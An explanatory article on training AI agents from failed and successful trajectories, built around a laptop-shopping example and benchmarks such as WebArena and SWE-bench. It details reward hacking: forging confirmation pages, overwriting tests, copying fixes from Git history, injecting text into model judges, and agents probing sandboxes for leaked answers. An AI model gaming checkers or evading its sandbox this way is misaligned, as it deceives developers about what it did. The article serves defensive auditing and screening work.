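# Training AI Agents on Their Failed Attempts, and the Risk of Rewarding Lucky Shortcuts

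## What is trained, and what counts as success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns by calling tools or operating web pages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers with text, an agent can search a shop, fill in a form, edit a file or place an order, and it receives the result of each action before producing the next. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt many tasks, scoring each attempt automatically, and adjusting the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behavior in low-scoring attempts less likely. The score usually covers only the end result, so an agent can earn it by luck, or by a trick that satisfies the scoring program without completing the task. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did.

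### Turns and trajectories

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory from an online shop. The model receives this instruction and a text version of the shop's front page. It writes reasoning and then an action, such as typing "laptop 16 GB" into the search box. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action in the browser and returns the new page. A turn consists of one action, any reasoning before it, and the observation that the environment returns (here, the new page).

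A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the end; other writers call it an episode or a rollout. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

where *u* is the instruction, each *a* an action and each *o* an observation. The model produces only the actions. Its probability of producing the whole trajectory is therefore the product of the probabilities of the single actions, each given everything that came before:

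$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Here π with the subscript θ is the model with its current weights. The product matters because training can make a trajectory more or less likely only by changing the probabilities of the actions in it, both good and bad. This matters even for short trajectories. The expert demonstrations that Song and colleagues used averaged 4.9 turns in a simulated shop, 10.1 in a simulated household and 14.4 in a simulated science laboratory.

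### Outcome checkers and the benchmarks that supply them

When a trajectory ends, an outcome checker decides whether the task counts as done. The checker may be a short program or another language model. Most checkers return pass or fail, and some return a fraction. What the agent claims can differ from what it has achieved. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Researchers first wrote many of these checkers to compare models. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) points out that the same verdicts now also serve as training rewards, so a checker's mistakes affect what the agent learns.

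Seven benchmarks recur in this research. The closest to the laptop task is *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and cost less than 90 dollars. The attempt ends when the agent clicks "Buy", and the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

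The price term is 1 or 0, and the type factor lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind. If an instruction names two attributes, one option (colour) and a price limit, a product that is right except for its colour gets a reward of 3/4. Only a reward of 1 counts as success, though any product that meets the request can get it.

Two other benchmarks simulate environments in text. In ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the agent does six types of household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, and either completes the chore or fails. ScienceWorld (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 elementary-school-level science tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, and gives partial scores for subgoals.

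WebArena and WorkArena test agents on realistic websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office. Some of its checkers compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Others inspect the site. If the task was to post a question, for example, the checker looks for the required words in the newest post. Newer work, such as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), also uses WebArena-Verified, a release with audited tasks and deterministic checkers. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has 33 office tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform. For orders from a company catalogue, the checker queries the database for the right items, amounts and specifications. Its successor, *WorkArena++* (2024), adds 682 harder tasks.

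*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that require browsing, reading files and using tools. Each has one short answer, which the agent's answer must match almost exactly when a program compares them. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the agent must change code to fix a problem described in one of 2,294 real reports from 12 Python projects. In SWE-bench Verified, the screened version, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

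### Four attempts to buy a laptop

Let the cheapest suitable laptop in the shop cost $520 with 16 GB of memory, the preset option, and $460 with 8 GB. Let the outcome checker read the last page in the agent's browser and pass the attempt if that page is an order confirmation naming this laptop with 16 GB. Four trajectories might then look like this:

| Trajectory | Actions, in order | Order in the shop's database | Verdict |
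|---|---|---|---|
| Sound success | Search; filter for 16 GB; sort by price; open the top listing; read the specification; buy | Right laptop, 16 GB | Pass |
| Lucky success | Search; open the first result; buy | Right laptop, 16 GB | Pass |
| Exploit | Search; filter for 16 GB; sort by price; open the top listing; type in the web address of a confirmation page for this laptop | None | Pass |
| Failure | Search; filter for 16 GB; sort by price; open the top listing; read the specification; select 8 GB; buy | Right laptop, 8 GB | Fail |

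A lucky success completes the task by chance or through a weak process. Here the agent never compared prices, and the shop happened to list the right laptop first. As a simple baseline, Yao and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It succeeded on 9.6% of WebShop's test instructions, and on 19% of a sample of 100 on Amazon, whose search engine is better. So a procedure that compares nothing can succeed about a tenth to a fifth of the time. In programming, *AgentLens* (2026) uses the name "Lucky Pass" for a correct code change that comes out of a poor process, such as repeating similar edits until one works.

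An exploit is a way to pass the outcome checker without doing the task as intended, and learning to use exploits is called reward hacking. In the example, the shop's software displays a confirmation page for any product number in the address, and the checker doesn't check the orders, so an agent can pass by opening that page without buying anything. An agent can learn to do this without any ill intent. If the payment form keeps returning errors, it might try the next page's address, and the reward then reinforces that choice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household version, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for how little clutter is visible could hide things in the wrong cabinets.

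"Shortcut" covers both lucky successes and exploits, but they need different remedies. A checker that queried the order database would reject the exploit but still pass the lucky success, because the right order is there. The checker in *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, has the same limitation. For a bank dispute, it tests whether the agent filed the dispute with the correct details, so an agent can pass without giving the customer the required disclosures. A separate process grader has to catch the omission. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when only the final answer counts, careful reasoning and a correct guess with an invented justification earn the same reward.

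Checkers can also mark successful attempts as failures. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test counted this as a failure.

The failed attempt in the table contains all six actions of the sound success, plus a click on 8 GB. The agent may have clicked it because of the lower price. The verdict is a single "fail" for all seven turns, so it doesn't show which one was wrong.

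### Why developers want the failures

Most attempts at hard tasks fail. When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The best model in the first SWE-bench tests solved 1.96%. Scores have since risen. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified within a single year. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one agent reached 64.8% on GAIA's public questions, whereas GPT-4 with plugins had scored about 15% on the benchmark two years before.

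Failures are still common in training, because developers often start from a weaker model than the best available, and because a model learns little more from tasks it always passes. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the small open model that Song and colleagues used for most of their experiments, completed none of the ALFWorld test tasks before training. After learning to imitate expert demonstrations, it still failed 40% of the test tasks set in the kinds of rooms it had trained on. A developer who keeps only the successes discards those failed attempts, including every attempt at tasks the agent has never solved.

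Imitating successes also doesn't train a model to distinguish a harmless detour from a fatal mistake. Imitation makes the demonstrated actions more likely, and all other actions become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. In a thousand demonstrations of correct laptop purchases, the preset memory option is always left alone, so none of them shows what happens after a click on 8 GB. A pair of trajectories that differ in that click shows its effect. Song and colleagues found that learning from such comparisons helps. On ScienceWorld tasks unlike those in training, their model averaged 53.0 points out of 100 after imitating experts, 54.3 after also imitating its own successes, and 65.0 when it learned from its failures by comparison with expert successes.

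### Three ways to train

Imitation is the simplest method. The developer collects successful trajectories and trains the model to reproduce the actions in them, but not the instructions or observations, so that it does not learn to write web pages. The trajectories may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the agent itself. In the last case, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the agent attempts each task many times and the developer keeps only the trajectories that pass the outcome checker. Three of the four laptop trajectories pass.

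Training on preference pairs uses the failures too. Each pair consists of two trajectories for the same task, or two actions from the same state, and training should make one more likely and the other less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better member relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Pairing the sound success with the failure teaches the agent to leave the memory option alone. But a developer who trusts the checker could also pair the exploit, as the better member, with the failure. The agent would then learn to prefer a forged confirmation page to an honest purchase with one wrong click.

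In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps producing new trajectories as it is trained. It attempts a batch of tasks, the outcome checker turns each result into a reward, and an update makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the agent usually earns from the same state. This difference in reward is the action's advantage, which many current methods estimate by comparing several attempts at one task. A penalty usually keeps the agent from drifting too far from the starting model. Because the agent generates its own data, it can discover exploits as well as solutions that no demonstrator showed it.

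Yao and colleagues found early on that reward can change an agent's habits. They used reinforcement learning to further train a WebShop agent that had learned by imitation. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but its rate of full success slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. The average trajectory shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent chose the requested options less accurately. This was not an exploit, since WebShop's formula gives partial credit for buying a roughly suitable product. That partial credit is probably why the agent drifted towards quick purchases.

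### The order of the steps

Before the laptop agent makes any attempts, the developer checks the shop and the outcome checker for ways to pass without buying anything. The developer then collects trajectories and screens out successes like the one where the agent took the first result. The remaining successes and the failures are used to make the preference pairs. Next, the developer tries to find the turns that decided each outcome, for instance with a branch rollout, which returns to a middle point of a trajectory, changes one action and continues to the end. In online reinforcement learning, the developer has to repeat this credit assignment and keep out new exploits at every update. Finally, the developer tests the agent on tasks where the shortcuts no longer work, such as a shop that lists an overpriced laptop first.

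## Checking the environment before collecting trajectories

An outcome checker can make two kinds of error. It makes a false accept when it passes a trajectory that did not do the task as intended, such as the laptop attempt that ended on a forged confirmation page, and a false reject when it fails a trajectory that did do the task as intended. The lucky success in the laptop example is neither, because the agent ordered the right laptop. When researchers only compare models, these errors shift the scores, but in training they change what the agent learns, so it is worth looking for them before the agent's first attempt.

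### What the two errors do to training

A false accept labels a bad trajectory as a success. Imitation learning, DPO and online reinforcement learning then all make the agent more likely to repeat it.

A false reject labels a good trajectory as a failure. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this only wastes an example. In DPO or online reinforcement learning, it can make the model less likely to take actions that worked. The worst preference pair combines a false accept with a false reject, so that an exploit is preferred over a sound success.

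The damage depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of the failed attempts and wrongly rejects 20% of the successful ones. Over 1,000 attempts, a weak agent and a strong one would produce these training sets:

| True successes | Passes | Bad trajectories among the passes | Fails | Good trajectories among the fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 45 (36%) | 875 | 20 (2%) |
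| 600 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 500 | 120 (24%) |

With the weak agent, more than a third of the attempts marked as successes are false accepts, even though the checker correctly rejects 95% of the failures. False accepts therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, where successes are scarce. False rejects matter more as the agent improves.

The 20% in this example is realistic. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The agent attempted WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, in four settings. The reviewers found 47 successes that the checkers had rejected, between 15.5% and 24.6% of the true successes depending on the setting. Some answers were correct but in the wrong format. In other runs, the checker missed a change that the agent had made to the site, or the agent spoiled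 a valid result with an incompatible last action. The checkers had failed 468 runs in total, so if those runs were used for training, about a tenth of the trajectories labeled as failures would be successes. The reviewers did not examine the passing runs, so the audit does not measure how often the checkers accepted failed attempts.

### Five checks and what they catch

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) separates two conditions an environment should meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how benchmark developers report their results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li et al., 2026)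 lists 30 yes-or-no questions from the viewpoint of computer security. The following checks draw on both lists.

**One check is to run an agent that does nothing.** It should fail every task, and running it takes almost no compute. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38%, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passes, the customer requests something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the checker accepts any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. A do-nothing agent also passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. Training on tasks like these would reward an agent for giving up at once. Another useful check is to run an agent that returns all the data it can find. Such an agent passed 40% of the airline tasks, which exposes checkers that test only whether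 the right words appear and ignore the text around them.

**The developer checks whether the agent can reach the answers.** They list every place that holds reference answers, test files or grading criteria, including the public internet and the code repository's history, and try to open each one with the agent's own tools. The US standards agency NIST found models that looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges online. It calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the grading. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' commit histories. The copied fixes were correct, so a better checker would not have helped.

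**An agent should have only the privileges its task requires.** This usually rules out an administrator account and write access outside its working folder. Excess privileges seldom break a checker by themselves, but they make other flaws easier to exploit. In the laptop shop, an agent that can click and type in the page but not enter web addresses cannot open the confirmation page directly.

The checker should run where the agent has no write access, and it should collect its own evidence. The laptop checker does not meet the second requirement because it relies on the last page in the agent's browser instead of the shop's order database.

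**Grading a sample by hand** catches mistakes of meaning, which the other four checks mostly miss. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, which adds up to 53, and the language model judging the answer accepted it. A human grader would have caught the error by adding the two times and comparing the sum with the reference.

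The sample should include fails as well as passes. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked, because the live websites had changed while the checkers still looked for old page elements. This lowered a leading open agent's measured success in that section by 28 percentage points. The checklist also recommends examining outliers. If agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. Small samples still leave considerable doubt. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen passes and finds no false accepts can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of all passes are false accepts.

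### How widely used benchmarks fared

Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025. They classed 25 as agentic, focused on 17, and examined ten with open code in detail, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld. They gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied, and when they found an issue, they ran experiments to measure its effect. Seven of the ten contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

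The amount of score inflation varied widely, which these counts don't show. WebArena's string matching and its model judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could score 100% without completing a job by overwriting the tests that graded them. A developer could train on WebArena with some care, but it would be reckless to train on SWE-Lancer.

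The checklist depends on someone reading the benchmark's code and judging each item. The Berkeley team automated the search with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in the experiments) through three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt, and marks every point where material from the evaluated agent enters the checker. Next it scans the code for eight classes of flaw, helped by conventional code-analysis tools. Finally it builds an exploit, runs it, and revises it until the score stops rising. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

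Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks. Six cover programming, machine-learning engineering and command-line work: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-Bench, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench. The other four are WebArena, OSWorld, the networking benchmark NetArena and the mixed collection AgentBench. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Only AgentBench stayed below 90%. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by the Berkeley team scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack later reached a near-perfect score on OSWorld, so a moderate score in one audit does not guarantee that the remaining tasks are safe.

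BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in the eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Agent and checker share an environment | Run the checker elsewhere |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference answers | Keep them out of the agent's environment |
| Agent text run as code | The checker executes text that the agent wrote | Treat the text as data in a fixed format |
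| Model judge open to instructions | The agent's answer can pass for part of the judge's instructions | Mark off the answer and add rule-based checks |
| Weak string matching | The right words pass in any context | Require an exact or near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the logic | Some cases skip the test, or a crash counts as a pass | Run the do-nothing agent and count crashes as fails |
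| Unverified results | The checker reads scores or logs that the agent could have changed | Recompute the result outside the agent's reach |
| Excess privileges | The agent has rights that the task does not require | Remove them |

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Missing isolation and unverified results were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores, because one such flaw usually exposes every task. These flaws are easy to miss when reading the code, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Zhu and colleagues had given it full marks for isolation because the agent could not reach the reference solutions, and had noted no vulnerabilities in its implementation. BenchJack still scored nearly 100% on it, because the tests run in an environment that the agent's submission can alter, and the checker accepts whatever results the tests produce.

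### From possible exploits to actual ones

BenchJack measures what a checker would accept. It was instructed to get the highest score without doing the tasks, and it could study the checker's code at length. An agent in training doesn't have that goal and usually can't study the code. It may never find the flaw BenchJack used, or it may find a different one by trial and error over thousands of attempts. A near-perfect BenchJack score is therefore a good reason to repair an environment, but it does not predict how often a trained agent will cheat.

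Records of real runs come closer to answering that question. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) assembled 456 trajectories and had three annotators review each one. They found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69%, including failed attempts at an exploit. The trajectories came from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, but the selection was far from random, so 69% is not the rate at which agents normally cheat. Zheng and colleagues kept only tasks with a fixed version and runs with complete records, and the corpus mixes exploits that arose naturally with others that someone had elicited. Most of the corpus, 383 trajectories, came from the public checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 run on its tasks, while SkillsBench supplied 55 trajectories out of 23,648 runs. The 314 trajectories are about 1% of the original pool, but we can't tell from the corpus how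 many of the other runs contained reward hacking.

The median first exploit attempt in the corpus came 60% of the way through a trajectory, after legitimate work, so a reviewer who reads only the opening turns will often miss it. A task with an exposed flaw can still produce legitimate successes. In one task, agents had to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent inferred the groups from the records, as intended, and another copied them from answer files it found online, but both received full reward.

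Zheng and colleagues also worked out which precautions would have blocked the exploits they had traced. The most effective is running the checker in a separate environment, which removes 82% to 95% of the cases in which the agent could see hidden material, change the checker's files, pass undeclared material to the checker, or influence the place from which the score is read. Hiding the checker's files until grading begins achieves most of the reduction in cases where the agent could see hidden material. Giving the agent an unprivileged account removes about half of those cases and about half of the cases where it could change the checker's files. Blocking the network removes only 2%, because nearly all the exploits in this corpus were local, so that figure is of little use for assessing web agents, which cannot work without a network.

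No form of isolation helped when the checker counted a crash as a pass or tested the wrong thing. A developer needs to catch those flaws by running deliberately broken submissions through the checker and grading submissions by hand.

Good records are also worth setting up before the first trajectory, because developers cannot add them afterwards. The BenchShield monitoring system logs events on the server side, such as which files reached the checker and where the reward came from. It gave a verdict on 87.5% of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A language model given the task, the agent's transcript and the result, but none of the server-side records, was right 36% of the time.

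### Repaired benchmarks

Patching works when a benchmark's basic design is sound. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit that BenchJack had found, and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds of patching, that share dropped below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a different auditor might still find exploits there. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. Developers have to redesign a checker that relies on results from an environment the agent controls.

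People have also repaired benchmarks by hand. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected checkers that did not match their tasks. It replaced word matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a price, and made the checkers inspect the site's stored data when a task should change something. False rejects fell by about 11% on the one agent tested. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited and revised another web benchmark.

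The format of the answers changed as well. In the original benchmark, a catch-all "N/A" covered every impossible task, and the model judge also accepted an empty reply. According to the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the agent must now state which kind of operation it performed and how it ended, with a specific code such as "not found" or "permission denied". An agent that does nothing can't supply these fields.

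Even the repaired version needs checking before use. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because they depend on a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available for download. In training, an agent would fail such tasks whatever it did. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found a new kind of false reject. One of the new checkers looks for a particular request from the browser, so it cannot credit an agent that gets the same result through the site's programming interface. The paper kept the revised instructions but went back to WebArena's original checks of the final answer or the state of the site where possible. Training with the stricter checker would teach the agent to avoid a route that works, so the hand-graded sample should include successes reached by unusual routes.

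## Screening the successes for luck and exploits

Even a repaired environment will pass some trajectories that an agent should not learn from. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and produces 20 sound successes, 8 exploits and 72 failures. The outcome checker passes both the successes and the exploits, so 8 of the 28 passing trajectories, or 29%, are exploits. On a harder task with the same 8 exploits but only 5 sound successes, that share rises to 62%.

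An exploit used in 8% of all attempts would still account for most of the examples the model imitates in rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the harder task. The developer therefore has to screen the passes before training on them.

### Copied solutions in a real training run

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *MACO-RL*. They used online reinforcement learning to train 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on coding, terminal and office tasks. In CodeWorld, one of their environments, the agent adds a feature to an existing software project and earns a reward only if all the tests for the new feature and the old functions pass. In an early run, the agent copied an existing implementation in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories, but in 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

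Dividing one figure by the other shows that at most 29% of the trajectories earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without copying. Successes without copying were scarce because the tasks were hard. When Zhang and colleagues tested another Qwen model on the CodeWorld tasks, it failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them.

The agent found the finished code in leftover build folders, spare copies of the source, packaged archives and a package manager's cache. It also copied a fix on SWE-bench Verified. In a task from the web framework Django, it used Git, which stores a project's history, to display the developers' own fix, and then made the same change. More tests would not have exposed any of this, as with the fixes that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied from commit histories. Zhang and colleagues removed the history that revealed fixes, the build folders, the installed copies and the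 duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before grading, so that editing them would not help an agent.

Undetected copying can also distort the choice of tasks. The sampling method in *MACO-RL* gives most attempts to tasks the agent has solved at least once, and favors those it solves about two times in eight. A copied solution counts as a success, so a task with a leaked solution would move into this group and receive more attempts. Screening should therefore come before calculating success rates.

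Training can collapse when a weak process keeps earning full reward. This happened in Claw-Anything, another of their environments, where a language model helps to grade office tasks. At step 93, one trajectory received full reward although the software had rejected malformed tool calls 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 Claw-Anything training trajectories contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of the turns, and the reward collapsed. Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, but training deteriorated again. Shorter attempts did not prevent another collapse. Training stayed stable for 100 steps after they began ending each attempt at its first malformed call and giving it zero reward.

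They blame the lenient grading, which fits the order of events. The grading may not be the whole explanation, since tool use also broke down in a later experiment that alternated between task types instead of mixing them in each update.

### Agents that look for leaks

Closing the leaks does not stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had deleted all later Git history. The agents could read the code but not change it. Since the known fix was not available to them, the study counts attempts to recover it, not exploits that earned a reward.

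Gui sorts these attempts into three levels of severity:

- **Low:** the agent looks for the fix in commits (saved versions of the project) made after the version it was given.
- **High:** it searches Git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to any more.
- **Critical:** it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the disk, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

Listing the project's full history with a routine command and reproducing a fix from memory both count as honest work. No screen could reliably distinguish a remembered fix from one the agent reasoned out.

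Nearly every model made such attempts. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was to query the installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. The only two tasks with no attempts were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a media type to the description of an image format. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks, so the arithmetic above, which kept the number of exploits at 8 while the sound successes fell from 20 to 5, is probably too optimistic for an environment that does leak.

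The same doubt applies to some of the other flagged actions. Listing the installed system headers is rated critical, yet a programmer might do that for good reasons. The read-only setting may also have encouraged agents to search elsewhere, because they could not test their ideas. Gui believes the models acquired the habit by training in environments that leaked answers. The study covered only finished models, so it can't confirm this.

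Some of these trajectories are hard to classify. On one FFmpeg task, the model GLM-5.3-Flash tried to download the current source code, found the network blocked, looked for later commits, and then worked out a fix by analyzing the code. If a run like this passed the tests, its result would be sound, but a model trained to imitate the whole trajectory would also learn to attempt the download. A developer can discard such a trajectory or exclude the offending turns from imitation.

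### Correct results from a weak process

Lucky successes are harder to spot than exploits, because the result is right and the agent has broken no rule. *AgentLens* searches for them among 1,136 passing trajectories from eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its software labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what the agent has done so far, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent edits it and usually as verification afterwards. In a sample of 192 actions, the labels matched the consensus of seven annotators 93.8% of the time.

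The next step is to build a reference graph for each task from up to five other passing trajectories. Trajectories that begin with equivalent actions share a path, which splits where they diverge, so the graph contains several known routes to a correct fix. The trajectory being scored is never part of its own graph. The comparison gives a quality score:

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

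Each term runs from 0 to 100:

- *C* is the share of the best-matching path that the trajectory covers.
- *H* is coherence, which falls when the agent returns to an earlier stage of work or blindly retries an action.
- *S* is the share of the reference's kinds of work (exploration, implementation and so on) that the agent also did.
- *W* compares the order of these kinds of work.
- *A* measures how closely the single actions match those in the graph, in roughly the same order.
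- *O* is 100 for every pass and 0 for every failure.

A passing trajectory is Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and a Lucky Pass below 47. By this measure 229 passes (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The Lucky Passes fall into five categories:

| Category | Passes | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-Force Convergence | 42 | Retried until something worked, wasting about 20 of 36 actions on average |
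| Incomplete Implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix, which passed because the tests did not cover the rest |
| Minimal and Unverified | 19 | Made a fix within eight actions and never tested it |
| Divergent-but-Valid | 15 | Reached a valid fix by a route that the graph did not contain |
| Excessive Exploration | 5 | Searched at length without focus, in one case for 57 actions after the tests had passed |

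The rate of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of passes by Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% of those by GPT-4.1. A model with a high pass rate could still have a high rate of Lucky Passes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes were Lucky, and it produced 17 of the 19 in the Minimal and Unverified category. Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of all Lucky Passes. How much screening a training set needs therefore depends on which model and tasks it came from.

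The 10.7% figure needs some caution because the score partly measures how closely a trajectory resembles other solutions. Of the 100 possible points, 65 depend on the comparison with the reference graph, 25 on coherence, and 10 on the outcome, which every passing trajectory receives. The 15 Divergent-but-Valid trajectories score badly mainly because other agents worked differently, and without them the rate drops to 9.4%. The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. It comes from a threshold that separated passes from failures in a pilot study using a different version of the score, not from people's judgments of which passes were lucky.

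A third of the Lucky Passes are classed as Incomplete Implementation. If the agent fixed only part of the fault, the pass was a false accept rather than a lucky success, and the remedy is a better test suite. The task with the most Lucky Passes, 16, comes from the networking library Requests. In two of the passing trajectories that *AgentLens* describes for this task, the agent never edited the source code. Either the tests accept the unmodified code or the record is missing an edit.

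A simpler filter for wasted effort would not have found the same trajectories. Regression loops, in which an agent falls back to earlier work, occurred in 47.6% of the Ideal passes but only 18.0% of the Lucky ones. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but they wasted 11.4 actions per instance in Lucky passes and 2.7 in Ideal ones.

The reference graph can contain shortcuts because any pass may be used to build it. In a separate test, leaving Lucky Passes out of the graphs raised the measured rate only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Excluding them could matter more where exploits are common. If 43% of the passes were copies, as in CodeWorld, about 94% of graphs built from five random passes would contain at least one copy, and a trajectory that copied the solution might look normal.

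*AgentLens* also does not show that Lucky Passes harm training, because the study trained no model on them. The paper describes an experiment that would settle the question, in which one copy of a model is fine-tuned on passes selected for quality and another on an equal number of random passes, and the two are compared on new tasks. Until someone runs it, removing Lucky Passes is a precaution that discards about a tenth of the successes, including some valid but unusual solutions.

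### Comparing the screens

A developer can screen passing attempts with fixed rules, a model judge, a process score, a second checker or repeated runs. These methods differ in how well they catch cases like the lucky purchase and the forged confirmation page from the laptop task.

| Screen | Lucky purchase | Forged confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against typing in web addresses | Misses it | Catches it |
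| Model judge that reads the trajectory | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Process score based on other passes | Probably catches it | May miss it |
| Second checker that queries the order database | Misses it | Catches it |
| Repeated runs in the same shop | Miss it | Miss it |

The process score may miss the forged confirmation because the first four actions match those in the sound success. Combining the second checker with a model judge would cover both cases reasonably well.

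**Rules** take little compute and produce the same result every time, but each one covers a narrow set of actions. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a coding agent obtain reference code during training from the Git history, with command-line download tools, through Python's package installer, and with Python's networking libraries. A rule against any one of these methods would have left the other three open. They blocked all four by disabling Git, hiding its folder and allowing network connections only to approved services. A rule can also be too broad. Rejecting every trajectory that lists the Git history would remove much of what Gui regards as honest work.

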